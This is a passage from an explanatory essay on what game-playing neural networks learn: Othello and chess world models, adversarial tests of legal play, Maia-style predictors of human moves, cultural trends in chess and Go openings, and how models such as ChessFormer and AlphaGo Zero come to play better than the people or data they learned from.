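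The detour failures are harder to excuse, because even bad players make no illegal moves in the records and the test used only the model's top choice. The Othello network trained on tournament games completed every game legally without detours, but only one in twenty with them. Its ability to play legally seems to have depended on positions resembling those that experts reach.

### Chess against an adversary

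In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested chess models without a probability threshold. They trained 24 models on random, human and engine games, and those trained on the larger datasets had legal-move rates between 99.75% and 99.98%. Each model then faced an opponent that chose the legal move after which the model gave the highest probability to an illegal reply. A model is *sound* if its chosen move is legal after every legal sequence. One illegal reply disproves this, and none of the 24 models was sound.

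The adversary played against the model trained on 16 million Lichess games to predict the next move. It forced an illegal move in about 39% of games that began with openings from the training data, 67% of games that began with 20 random moves, and 86% of games that began with 60 random moves. The researchers suggest that the model had looked sound because its moves kept returning games to familiar positions.

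Training on random games didn't solve the problem here. The adversary beat the next-move model trained on 10 million random games 97% of the time. This model did better than the Lichess model only in an easier test, where each model's top-ranked moves were played for both sides and White's illegal moves were corrected. It made an illegal move in 17% of those games, compared with 29% for the Lichess model. This is possibly because chess positions often have dozens of legal moves. A model trained on random games gives them all similar, small probabilities, so a small error can make an illegal move the most probable.

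Balogh and Jelasity also found little connection between the board their probes decoded and the moves the models chose. When an attack meant to confuse the probe made the Lichess model play an illegal move, that move was usually illegal on the decoded board too. This seems to contradict Karvonen's editing results, but Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, while Karvonen's successful edits were made earlier in the network. In Karvonen's smaller network, editing the fifth of eight layers made 85.5% of moves legal on the edited board. Editing the last layer made 42.5% legal, hardly better than no edit, perhaps because the network had finished using the board by then. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) compares a transformer's activations to scratch paper that many layers write on and read from, so controlling the board may require edits at several layers. Probing a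 different layer would not change the fact that the models made illegal moves.

### Planets and new tasks

Another way to test what a model has learned is to give it a new task that depends on the same rules. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this with planetary orbits in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* Under Newton's law of gravitation, the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The researchers trained a transformer on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an *R*² (the share of variation explained) above 0.9999.

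The researchers then trained the model further to predict forces, giving it the true force at 1% of the points in our solar system. Its predictions at the other points were poor. After a larger round of training on 10,000 solar systems, they searched for the formula that best described the model's predictions. They repeated the search on five samples of solar systems and got a different nonsensical formula each time. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass and not on distance. A comparison model given the masses, positions and velocities directly yielded Newton's law every time.

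In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace part of this failure to the original model's design. The model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and started with unrelated representations for neighbouring bins, so it had to learn which positions were close together, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead used continuous coordinates and added noise during training. With 100 past positions as input, their transformer's activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (*R*² about 0.998) and the forces less well (about 0.9). With only the last two positions, *R*² was 0.999 for the forces and about 0.9 for the ellipse.

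The same architecture can learn Kepler's geometry or something much closer to Newton's mechanics, depending on how much of the past it receives. The ellipse version predicted better over long stretches, so choosing the model with the lowest error would have meant rejecting the one closer to the deeper law. However, Liu and colleagues used simpler orbits and relied on probes, and they didn't show that the force version would pass the new-task test.

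Vafa and colleagues gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained models further on a small sample, and checked whether the models gave the same label to different games that reached the same board. The transformer scored 0.70 if it had first been trained on Othello games and 0.71 if it had not. When they trained a model further to reconstruct boards, it often got the board wrong. But the wrong board frequently had exactly the same legal moves as the real one, so the model had recovered enough of the board for its original training task.

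### Full rules, partial rules or heuristics

A network that predicts the next move well may therefore have learned the full rules, part of them, or a collection of heuristics that work on familiar games. These can be hard to tell apart inside a network. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues found neurons that each detect a board pattern that makes a particular move legal. Enough of these neurons would amount to the rule for legal moves, written out case by case. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network often had the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Simpler cues may be enough when few squares are empty. But editing the network's representation of the board still changed its predictions in endgames, so it seems to use both the board and simpler cues.

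The evidence that a network learned the full rules of legal play is strongest for the Othello network trained on 20 million random games, which passed the editing, compression, distinction and detour tests. The chess networks trained on human games have an internal representation of the board that affects their moves, but they can still make illegal moves, especially in positions that people rarely reach. The evidence is weakest for the Othello network trained on tournament games, though this may be due as much to its small dataset as to the experts' habits.

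To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train one model on human games and another on the same amount of random play, then test both models on both kinds of game. *Chess-World-Model* (2026), a benchmark built on ten million games, provides part of this comparison with a test set of games whose moves are chosen uniformly at random from the legal ones. Knowing players' habits doesn't help a model on these games, which follow the same rules as any other.

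## What human-move predictors pick up from chess and Go players

The rules of chess determine which moves are legal, but to predict which one a person will play, a network has to learn what makes players prefer some legal moves to others. One factor is the quality of the moves. Researchers who study how culture spreads have looked for other factors in records of chess and Go, and their results suggest what a network could learn from the same records.

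### What chess players respond to

Players sometimes choose a move for reasons that have little to do with its strength. In the eighteenth century, declining a gambit (an offered piece) could seem ungentlemanly. The Berlin Defence became popular after Vladimir Kramnik used it to win the world championship in 2000. In *Cultural transmission of move choice in chess*, Lappo, Rosenberg and Feldman (2023) tried to measure such influences in 3.45 million games that strong players played between 1971 and 2019.

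They started from a model in which nobody judges moves at all. Each year, players who reach a given position copy a move at random from the games that reached it the year before. If 60% captured a pawn last year, about 60% will do so this year. Lappo and colleagues then gave each move *i* a weight *w*, so that its expected share next year is

*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ / Σ *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ,

where *x* is the number of games in which players chose the move this year. If all the weights are equal, this is pure copying. Suppose players chose one move in 600 games and another in 400, and the weights are 1 and 1.1. The second move's expected share then rises from 40% to 440/1,040, or about 42%.

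In Lappo and colleagues' model, a move's weight could depend on how popular it was (frequency-dependent bias), how well it did among all players (success bias), and how well it did for the year's top 50 players and how often they played it (prestige bias). They fitted the model to three opening positions and got a different result for each.

In the first position, White has opened by moving the queen's pawn two squares. Black usually replies with the same pawn move (d5) or by bringing out a knight (Nf6). Players chose each reply more often than pure copying would predict when it was rare, and less often when it was common, by up to 1.9 percentage points. Win rates and the habits of the top 50 players had no visible effect.

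Avoiding popular moves can make sense in chess, because opponents prepare for the moves they expect. Popularity then makes a move less effective, just as Lewis's campers find less firewood where others are also looking. But the same pattern could appear if players ignored popularity. Suppose every player has a fixed 45% chance of replying d5. After a year in which 50% happened to choose it, the share would fall back to about 45%, and after a year at 40% it would rise again. Compared with a model in which players only copy each other, this would look like players avoiding popular moves.

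In the second position, from the Caro–Kann opening, White can capture a pawn (exd5) or push past it (e5). The capture became less common over the years, and its weight depended on its win rate among all players, which suggests success bias. Chess engines also prefer the push. In the third, from the Najdorf Sicilian, a one-square pawn move at the edge of the board (h3) spread quickly. However common the move already was, players chose it more often than copying predicts, and its weight rose with the top 50 players' results with it. Lappo and colleagues interpret this as prestige bias. They also note that strong engines introduced such pawn moves, and that top players often have teams who study engine suggestions.

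So h3 may have spread because players admired those who used it, or because it was good and the top players found out first. The model can't distinguish between these explanations because it contains no engine evaluations. Lappo and colleagues point out that a player who sees h3 win in a top tournament, studies it and concludes that it is strong leaves the same record as a player who simply copies it.

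### What Go players respond to

Go players seem to copy popular moves more than avoid them. *Strategic social learning and the population dynamics of human behavior* (Beheim, Thigpen and McElreath, 2014) studied the first move of 31,137 professional games. Black nearly always begins in a corner, usually on the 4-4 point (the fourth line from both edges) or the 3-4 point. The researchers predicted this choice from the player's own choices over the previous two years, other professionals' choices, and how often each opening had won.

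An average player chose the 4-4 point 53% of the time. The predicted rate rose to 59% if the 4-4 point had appeared in 60% of recent professional games, and to 61% if it had also won 10 percentage points more often than the 3-4 point. The player's own recent habits mattered about as much as other people's. Players aged 14 to 18 depended most on what others did, while Takemiya Masaki opened on the 4-4 point in all but six of 520 games as Black, whatever was popular at the time.

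The researchers avoided the worst of Manski's reflection problem by using past popularity to predict present choices, but they did not rule out correlated effects. If a new analysis gradually convinces professionals that the 4-4 point is good, its past popularity will predict its present popularity even if nobody copies anybody. Beheim and colleagues also warn that following successful players may just spread the arbitrary habits of an elite.

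The value of the 4-4 point also changed as opponents learned to answer it. Takemiya began winning with it in 1968, and others took it up. At that time White gave the same reply in nearly 80% of games. By 1977 White gave that reply in only about 30% of games, because players had found others that won more often. The 4-4 point then declined for a while, during which it won less often than the 3-4 point. The rules and the board had not changed, but a model trained on games from the early 1970s would have learned from a population in which the move worked better.

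A move can also disappear while its results are still good. Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, describes a reply for White at K16 that grew in popularity in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the twentieth century, said it was worse than the alternatives, and it soon vanished from professional play. Beheim plausibly treats this as an example of prestige bias, but Go Seigen may also have been right. A network trained on games up to 1995 would give K16 a fair probability, while one trained on later games would almost rule it out, and neither set of games would show whether the move was bad.

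Beheim's main study covers 118,348 games between human players from 1600 to 2024. If symmetric openings are counted as one, players used only 256 combinations of first and second moves, and eight of these make up 90% of the games. Some combinations that were standard for centuries have almost disappeared. A rule change explains part of this turnover. Around the early 1950s it became standard to give White extra points for moving second, so White no longer had to play as aggressively and Black could no longer play as defensively.

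Superhuman programs changed these first moves surprisingly little. The mix of openings shifted sharply in 2018, but within a few years it was changing no faster than before 2016, and the main families of openings stayed the same. Beheim concludes that human players had already found much of what the programs would have recommended. This is some evidence that the surviving openings are good, but weaker evidence that they are better than the openings nobody plays, because players have no reason to drop a convention when a program rates an alternative equally highly. Beheim's result also comes mainly from the first two moves, with a similar pattern for the next three, so later opening moves may have changed more.

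### How Go players changed after AlphaGo

Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and programs of similar strength soon became available to everyone. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined whether professionals then played better or only differently. They took 5.8 million moves from the first 60 turns of games between 1950 and 2021 and used the superhuman program KataGo to compare the winning chances after each move with those after KataGo's own choice.

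By this measure, the quality of professional play hardly changed for 66 years, then rose quickly. Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence of moves not found in any earlier game in the data. After the programs arrived, novel moves came earlier in games. They scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves on the quality index before the programs, and only about 0.09 points lower afterwards.

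Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of this improvement, so players must have learned something more general. Shin and colleagues found that the roughly 60% of human moves that differed from KataGo's choice had improved too. Moves 21 to 50 had also improved, although about 99% of games have left every known sequence by move 21. So had replies to opponents who departed from the program's preferred line.

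That could still include a preference for the programs' style. A player who picked up KataGo's habits along with its knowledge would score better for both, because KataGo is also used to score the moves. But KataGo is far stronger than any human player, so moves closer to its choices are probably better in most cases.

*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that a program similar to AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, agreed with human players more and more often over 300 years of replayed games, with a steep rise from 2017. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes a study in which Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to such a program, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. This suggests that the programs caused the improvement, rather than something else that affected all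 players at about the same time.

### Maia and its successors

The cultural studies follow the popularity of a few opening moves. A human-move predictor has to deal with every position in a game, including positions that nobody has seen before. McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built one for chess called Maia. They used the same type of network as strong self-taught engines but trained it by behaviour cloning on human games from the website Lichess. There are nine versions, each trained on players near one rating between 1100 and 1900. (Chess ratings run from roughly 500 for weak players to 3000 for the strongest.)

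The usual test is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the model's first choice is the move the human played. Maia reached about 53% at best. The engine Leela Chess Zero reached 43% and Stockfish 38%, although both play far better chess. Each version of Maia did best on players rated close to those it was trained on.

Although the engines choose moves for their strength alone, the match rates don't show that strength explains about 40% of human choices and human habits another 10%. When several moves are equally good, an engine picks among them arbitrarily, so it may miss the human's move even if the human cared only about strength. Maia may also match some human moves because it has learned that they are good. It is more informative that each version of Maia predicts best for players near its own rating. Whether a move wins against perfect play doesn't depend on who makes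 it, so there would be no reason for a network that had learned only which moves win against perfect play to predict best for players rated 1100.

Later models need only one network for all ratings. Maia-2, by Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2024), takes both players' ratings as input. Allie, by Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2025), works like a language model and reads the whole list of moves so far. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained Maia-3, the newest Maia model, on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025. It represents each of the 64 squares separately and learns how squares are related in different kinds of position. It represents a rating by mixing a "weak" and a "strong" set of numbers. On a scale that runs to 5000, for example, a rating of 1500 is 70% the weak set and 30% the strong set.

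Monroe and colleagues compared these models on 884,049 positions from 2022 blitz games. The test leaves out the first 10 moves of each game, which are easy to memorise, and positions after a player's clock has dropped below 30 seconds.

| Model | Parameters | Sees earlier moves or positions | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia (version closest to the player's rating) | 92 million | No | 51.6% |
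| Maia-2 | 23 million | No | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | Yes | 53.7% |
| Allie | 355 million | Yes | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | Yes | 55.9% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | Yes | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, largest version | 79 million | Yes | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, a general language model, did better than the two older specialised models. Allie gained only 0.2 points from search, in which a program looks ahead at possible continuations. However, search that stays close to human play matters more in other games.

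An accuracy of 57% may be closer to the limit than it sounds. When players split 67%, 24% and 9% among three moves, even a model that estimates these shares exactly can be right at most 67% of the time, by always predicting the most popular move. Monroe and colleagues suspect that accuracy for weak and intermediate players levels off at around 50% because these players' choices vary so much.

Predictions of strong players' moves have more room to improve, and larger networks help several times as much with them as with predictions of weak players' moves. Strong players are more consistent, but their reasons for a move are harder to work out. This suggests that a model can't predict them well without learning a good deal about which moves work. If so, a network learns more about value from the same training objective when it imitates strong players.

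### How well the models predict blunders

Blunders are a useful test of whether a network has learned about people, because a model that had learned only which moves are good could not predict mistakes. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) describes a smaller chess model that receives the players' ratings, the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock. In rapid games, its first choice matched the human move 55.2% of the time, and its top five choices included the human move 91% of the time. (These figures aren't comparable with the table, because the games were slower and the test included openings.) But Kumar S reports that Otter systematically underpredicts blunders and says that all earlier models of human chess do too.

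Part of the reason is that researchers judge a model by its first choice. Suppose 60 out of 100 players find the right move in some position, and the other 40 make four different blunders, 10 players each. A perfect model of these players will always rank the right move first, because it is the most common. By this measure the model predicts no blunders, even though 40% of the players made one and the model may have given each blunder the correct 10% probability.

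Kumar S gives another explanation, that blunders are rare and so have little weight in training. This doesn't quite follow, because cross-entropy loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match the true frequencies, even frequencies as low as 1%. A limited model may well fail to match them, but showing this would require comparing the model's probabilities for blunders with how often people make them. Kumar S reports no such comparison.

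Predicting that a player will make a mistake is easier than predicting which mistake. McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a separate network to predict whether a player's next move would be a serious mistake, and it clearly outperformed simpler methods. In the example above, such a network could correctly assign a 40% chance to a blunder without having to predict which of the four it would be.

Taking a model's first choice therefore removes mistakes that vary from player to player, which is one way a model can play better than the people it learned from. Mistakes that the players share remain. If 60 of the 100 players fell into the same trap, the model's first choice would be the blunder. The model would also repeat an error that a generation of players learned from the same book.

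### What a model gains from past positions

In chess, apart from a few rules that depend on earlier moves, the current position determines which moves are good. A model that predicted people's moves only from the strength of their options should therefore gain almost nothing from seeing earlier positions. Monroe and colleagues tested this with the smallest version of Maia-3. Accuracy was 54.0% when the model saw only the current position, 55.4% when it also saw the previous seven, and still 55.4% when it saw the previous 31. The gain shrank steadily as players' ratings rose.

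A few chess rules depend on earlier moves. Castling is legal only if the king and rook haven't moved, an en passant capture is legal only immediately after the opponent's pawn has advanced two squares, and a player can claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. When Maia-3 is given only the current position, its input includes the placement of the pieces and the two ratings but none of this information, which earlier positions can sometimes supply. But these rules matter in few positions and apply equally to strong and weak players, so they probably explain little of the gain.

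The rest of the gain presumably comes from what the earlier positions reveal about the player. They may show a plan the player is likely to continue, a habit such as moving the same piece repeatedly, or signs that the player is having a bad day and playing below their rating. Monroe and colleagues suggest that such information makes weak players easier to predict. The test is evidence that Maia-3 has learned about people as well as positions. It doesn't show that the model has learned fashions or conventions, but it was unlikely to, because the test positions exclude the first 10 moves, where players are most likely to follow fashion.

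Otter seems to give much stronger evidence. Adding the last 20 moves raised its accuracy from 47.6% to 52.9%, and adding the clock raised it to 55.2%. The gain from past moves was about five points at every rating, whereas in Maia-3 it was concentrated among weak players. Kumar S concludes that ignoring past moves is the main weakness of models that see only the current position.

However, Otter predicts poorly without past moves or clock times. Its accuracy is then more than five points below what Maia-2's developers report for a network that also ignores the past. When neither network sees any history, the smallest Maia-3 network beats Maia-2 by two points on the same test, a larger gain than Maia-3 gets from adding history. Past moves may have helped Otter partly by making up for how poorly it reads the board.

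Otter's results in the first five moves of the game suggest the same thing. Adding past moves and clock times raised accuracy there by 12.6 points, the largest gain Kumar S reports for any stage. But so early in a game, the position usually shows which moves the players have made, apart from their order, so the list of moves can't add much information about a player's style. The list probably just made familiar openings easier for the network to recognise.

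The clock is a cleaner test than the list of moves, because a model can't infer the remaining time from the board. Adding the clock as an input raised Otter's accuracy by 2.4 points overall and by at least two points at every rating. People choose differently when they are short of time, partly because they make mistakes and partly because a simple move may serve a hurried player better than a stronger one that takes five minutes to follow up.

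### Asking a Go network to play in another year

Instead of one player's past moves, a predictor can be given a date, which provides information about a whole population. In July 2024, KataGo's developers released a network trained on human games. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks*, the user can tell it to predict players of a particular rank, or professionals of a particular year as far back as 1800. If the year changes and the board position stays the same, any difference in the predictions must come from what the network has learned about players of different periods.

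The release post, *KataGo v1.15.x*, gives the example of the 3-3 invasion, in which a player places a stone on the 3-3 point of a corner where the opponent already holds the 4-4 point. Players traditionally thought this was a poor idea early in the game, because the invader gains a small territory while the opponent gains strength facing the rest of the board. Self-taught programs played it early and often. The network's predictions about the invasion change very sharply when the user moves the year setting across 2017 and 2018.

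This evidence is suggestive but thin. The example comes from the developer's video of a less-trained version of the network, and the post gives no probabilities. According to KataGo's release notes, nobody had experimented with the model much. The basic result is also hardly surprising, because if professionals changed their play in those years, a network that receives the year as an input should learn the change.

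The result matters more for models that don't receive the year. Suppose professionals invaded in 5% of suitable positions before 2017 and in 45% after 2018, and a dataset contains equal numbers of both. A network trained without dates would predict 25%, which is wrong for both periods and doesn't measure how good the invasion is. The same applies to any other difference between groups that the training data leaves out. Maia's developers accounted for skill by training a separate network for each rating, but this approach only works for differences that developers know about and can measure.

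Although the change can be dated, it may reflect what players learned as well as fashion. The rules didn't change between 2016 and 2018, so neither did the result of the invasion under perfect play. But players had seen programs win with it and could study how to continue afterwards, which may have made it a better move for them than it had been for their teachers. Shin and colleagues found that play improved in the same years, which supports this explanation, although they measured the overall quality of play and not this one move. Some players surely also took it up because everyone else was doing so.

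KataGo can be used to examine the two explanations separately because it comes with both a self-taught network and a human-trained one. A researcher could collect the moves whose predicted probability changes most between the 2015 and 2020 settings and have the self-taught network evaluate them. Better knowledge would be the likelier explanation if the moves that gained popularity are clearly stronger than those they replaced, while fashion or convention would be likelier if the old and new moves are about equally strong. The same comparison across 1950 would have to allow for the extra points that White began to receive at about that time, since they changed the value of the moves.

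## How a model can play better than the people it learned from

A model that predicts human moves can play better than a typical player in its training data if it always plays the move it rates most likely. Playing better than the best of those players is harder. One way is to average many people's choices so that their errors cancel out. Another is to train the model on who won, as well as or instead of what people played. Unlike averaging, training on results can remove a mistake that most of the players share.

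### Averaging as a vote

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when averaging is enough. In their setting, *k* players all face the same range of positions, and each recorded move comes from one of them, picked at random. With unlimited data, behaviour cloning produces a model whose probabilities are the average of the players' own:

*f*(*a* | *s*) = (1/*k*) Σ *f*ᵢ(*a* | *s*).

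If the model picks its moves at random with exactly these probabilities, that is the same as picking one of the players at random and doing what that player would do. The model's average reward is then the average of the players' rewards, which can't be higher than the best player's. For example, if three players find the best move in 30%, 40% and 50% of positions, the model finds it in 40%.

To beat the best player in this setting, the model has to depart from the probabilities it learned, usually by lowering the *temperature*, τ. Sampling at temperature τ raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, while a temperature of 0.5 has the same effect as doubling β in the softmax choice model, which raised the most popular move's share from 67% to about 87%. As the temperature approaches zero, the model almost always plays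 the most probable move. Zhang and colleagues call this a majority vote, although the chosen move needs only the most votes, not more than half.

How well the vote works depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position. In one case, the other players are spread over six different errors, 10% on each. In the other case, 45% of players make the same error, which they learned from a popular textbook, and the remaining 15% are split evenly among three other errors. The table shows how often a model trained on these players would find the best move.

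| Temperature | Errors scattered | One error shared by 45% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 43% |
| 0.1 | nearly 100% | 24% |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 0% |

The same share of players find the best move in both versions, but the vote is always right in one and always wrong in the other. Collecting more games wouldn't help. The 45% may all be repeating one textbook author's opinion, just as a thousand people in an information cascade may all be following the judgement of the first two.

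Low temperatures also exaggerate preferences between equally good moves. If 55% of players choose one of two equally good openings, a model at a temperature close to zero always chooses it. Someone who saw only the model's games might conclude that the opening was much better than the alternative.

When errors are random, a model can outperform the only player it learned from. The player in Young's model who picks at random 30% of the time makes the best of three moves 80% of the time, and a low-temperature imitator makes it every time. Zhang and colleagues also prove a version of this result for specialists. Suppose one player is perfect in endgames and random in openings, and another is the reverse. In an endgame position with ten legal moves, the best move has an average probability of 55% across the two players, and each of the others has 5%. A low-temperature model trained on both players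 therefore plays both openings and endgames perfectly. These proofs apply only when errors are spread evenly over the available moves, whereas real players tend to make the same mistakes.

### The ChessFormer experiment

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained chess models called ChessFormer. (These are unrelated to the 2026 paper *Chessformer*, which describes Maia-3.) They started with about a billion Lichess games from 2023 and trained separate transformers on games by players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. The models received the moves and result of each game as text, without the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. The researchers had rated these levels by playing them against Maia.

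At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. The first model was therefore nearly 500 points above the best players in its data. On the usual rating scale, a player with a 500-point advantage should score about 95%. These two models beat the best players in their data only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not beat the best players in its data at any temperature.

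Most of the improvement seems to have come from avoiding blunders. The researchers used the chess engine Stockfish to evaluate positions from 100 games played by the model trained on the weakest players. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per move on average, but by more than five points in some positions. The share of its moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose only from 23% to 30%.

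Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model failed because its data were less varied. They say a player rated 1000 can be thought of as "a noisy 1500 rated player", but a player rated 1500 isn't a noisy version of one rated 2000. In positions with more than 100 recorded moves, they found that choices were less spread out in the dataset with the higher rating limit. This supports their explanation only partly, because choices can also be spread out when several moves are equally good, and then a vote has no errors to correct. The measure also leaves out most of the middle game, where few positions occur that often.

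The experiment doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that models of this size, trained this way, reach about 1500 whatever games they learn from. Training the same network on games between much stronger players would test this. If it then played well above 1500, the limit would come from the data.

The researchers also acknowledge a gap between the theory and the experiment. The theory assumes that every player could have supplied a move in every position, but in chess almost every position after about move 15 is new, so no one has supplied a move for it. The model has to estimate what players would do from positions it treats as similar, and the result depends on how well it judges similarity.

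### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025), Abreu, Zhang and colleagues describe three ways a model can outperform everyone it imitates. One is voting, which they call *skill denoising*. To study all three, they invented a large set of facts about fictional people and places, created simulated experts who each believed some true facts and some false ones, and trained the language model GPT-2 on what the experts wrote. When each expert was right about only 20% of the facts but their errors were independent, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as a single expert.

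Abreu and colleagues point out that real people who don't know a subject often share the same misconceptions, which defeats the vote. A model may still do well by *skill selection* if people write more about what they know. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 30% of questions about cryptography, while a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mix of questions, each scores 60%. If each supplies 80% of the training text on their own subject, the model's accuracy on legal questions is

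0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%,

and it is the same for cryptography. The model beats both of them even at temperature 1. This doesn't contradict the earlier theorem, which assumed that every contributor is equally likely to supply the answer to every question.

Skill selection could correct the textbook error as well. Suppose the 40% of players who know the best move reach that position twice as often as everyone else, perhaps because they like the opening. They supply 57% of the recorded moves, so the best move wins the vote again. If the textbook's readers are the ones who reach the position more often, the error wins by a larger margin.

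The third way, *skill generalization*, combines facts that no one person knows all of. One expert may know who employs a person, and another may know which city the employer is in. A model trained on both experts could name the city where the person works, although neither expert could. Unlike voting, this can produce a correct answer that appears nowhere in the data. But the model still has to build its answer from what people wrote, and it has no results to check their claims against.

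### AlphaGo and training on results

AlphaGo began by imitating people and then went on to learn from results. According to Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, the researchers first trained a network by behaviour cloning on 30 million positions from an online Go server. It predicted the human move 57% of the time. They then made a copy of the network and had it play against earlier versions of itself. The formulas for changing the network's parameters in the two stages are almost the same:

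imitation: change ∝ gradient of log *p*(*a* | *s*)

self-play: change ∝ *z* × gradient of log *p*(*a* | *s*).

In the imitation stage, *a* is the move a person played, and each update makes that move more probable. In self-play, *a* is the program's own move, and *z* is +1 if the program won the game and −1 if it lost, so moves from won games become more probable and moves from lost games become less probable. A bad move also becomes more probable if the program happens to win that game, but over many games bad moves should occur more often in losses. The copy started out identical to the original network, but after self-play it won more than 80% of its games against the original.

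A separate network then learned to estimate the chance of winning from any position. When first trained on human games, it memorised the results of individual games, and its error was twice as high on new games as on the ones it had seen. Training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game of self-play, solved this.

When it played, AlphaGo combined its networks with search. It looked ahead through many possible continuations, and at each step it followed the move with the highest

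*Q* + *u*, where *u* ∝ *P*/(1 + *N*).

Here *Q* is the move's average result in the search so far, *P* is the probability that the policy network gave it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. The search therefore starts with moves that have a high *P* and turns to others if the results are poor.

The network trained only on human moves worked better for *P* than the stronger self-play version. Silver and colleagues suggest that people choose a varied set of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on a single best one. But a network trained to estimate the chance of winning worked better when it learned from the self-play version's games than from the human-trained network's games. In AlphaGo, human choices were most useful for suggesting which moves to consider, and game results for deciding between them.

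### AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo Zero, the next main version, used no human games. DeepMind (2017) gave as one motive that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. As described by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the program started with random moves and knew little beyond the rules. A single network gave both move probabilities *p* and an estimate *v* of who would win. Leaving out a term that keeps the parameters small, training lowered

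(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*),

where *z* is the actual result and π(*a*) is how strongly the search favoured move *a*. The second part is the cross-entropy loss from behaviour cloning, with the search's choices in place of a person's. AlphaGo Zero is therefore also an imitator, but it imitates a version of itself that has had time to look ahead. As the network improves, so does the search that it learns from.

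After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so this match alone doesn't show that human data held the older program back. Silver and colleagues therefore trained a network of the same design on human games and gave it the same kind of search. The human-trained program was stronger at first, but AlphaGo Zero overtook it within 24 hours.

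The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, matching 54.3% of them against 49.0% for the self-play network. The paper's text says it was also better at predicting who won professional games, but the paper's figures show the opposite. Its mean squared error was 0.207, compared with 0.177 for the self-play network. If the figures are right, the self-play network predicted the winners better despite never having seen a human game. The comparison slightly favours self-play, because the researchers gave game results only one-hundredth of the normal weight when training on human games, to prevent memorisation.

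Much of AlphaGo Zero's strength came from search. A larger version, trained for 40 days, had a rating of 5,185 with search. Its network alone, playing its most probable move, had a rating of 3,055, a little below the 3,144 of the older AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui using search. ChessFormer doesn't search, so comparing it with AlphaGo Zero using search would exaggerate the difference between learning from people and learning from results.

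### Which human habits self-play rediscovers

Comparing the moves people play in two towns with no contact can help separate a move's value from its popularity, unless a shared teacher has influenced both towns. A self-play program avoids this problem because it learns without a human teacher. If it arrives at the same moves as people, the program and the people can't have learned them from a common source.

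AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences, or joseki, that professionals play. It couldn't have copied them, so this is good evidence that they follow from the rules of Go. But the corner sequence it played most often changed during training. After 10 hours it was a weak one, and after 47 hours it was a 3-3 invasion that is also common among professionals. Later, the program played a new variation more often. Ladders, long capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, are among the first things human beginners learn, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

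In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues studied AlphaZero, which applies the same approach to chess. They estimated how much each type of piece contributed to the network's evaluation of a position. Relative to a pawn, the pieces' values approached those chess players commonly use. They found that linear probes could recover many human concepts from the network's activations, such as whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so these ideas must be useful for playing chess, or at least closely related to ones that are.

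The evidence from first moves is more mixed. In recorded games from 1400 to 1800, White nearly always began by moving the king's pawn two squares, and first moves were about as varied as an even choice among 1.3 moves. By the end of the twentieth century, this figure had risen to 3.7 in top-level play. AlphaZero's choices narrowed during training, from an even choice among all 20 legal first moves to the equivalent of about seven. This suggests that the early preference for the king's pawn was partly habit. But McGrath and colleagues warn against reading too much into AlphaZero's opening preferences, because it learned from quick games with added randomness.

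Their most useful result for separating value from convention comes from training AlphaZero several times. In the Ruy Lopez, a popular opening, Black's two main third moves are Nf6 (the Berlin Defence, which Kramnik made fashionable) and a6. Many players now consider them equally good. Each column below shows the probabilities the network gave these moves, without search, after a separate training run.

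| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
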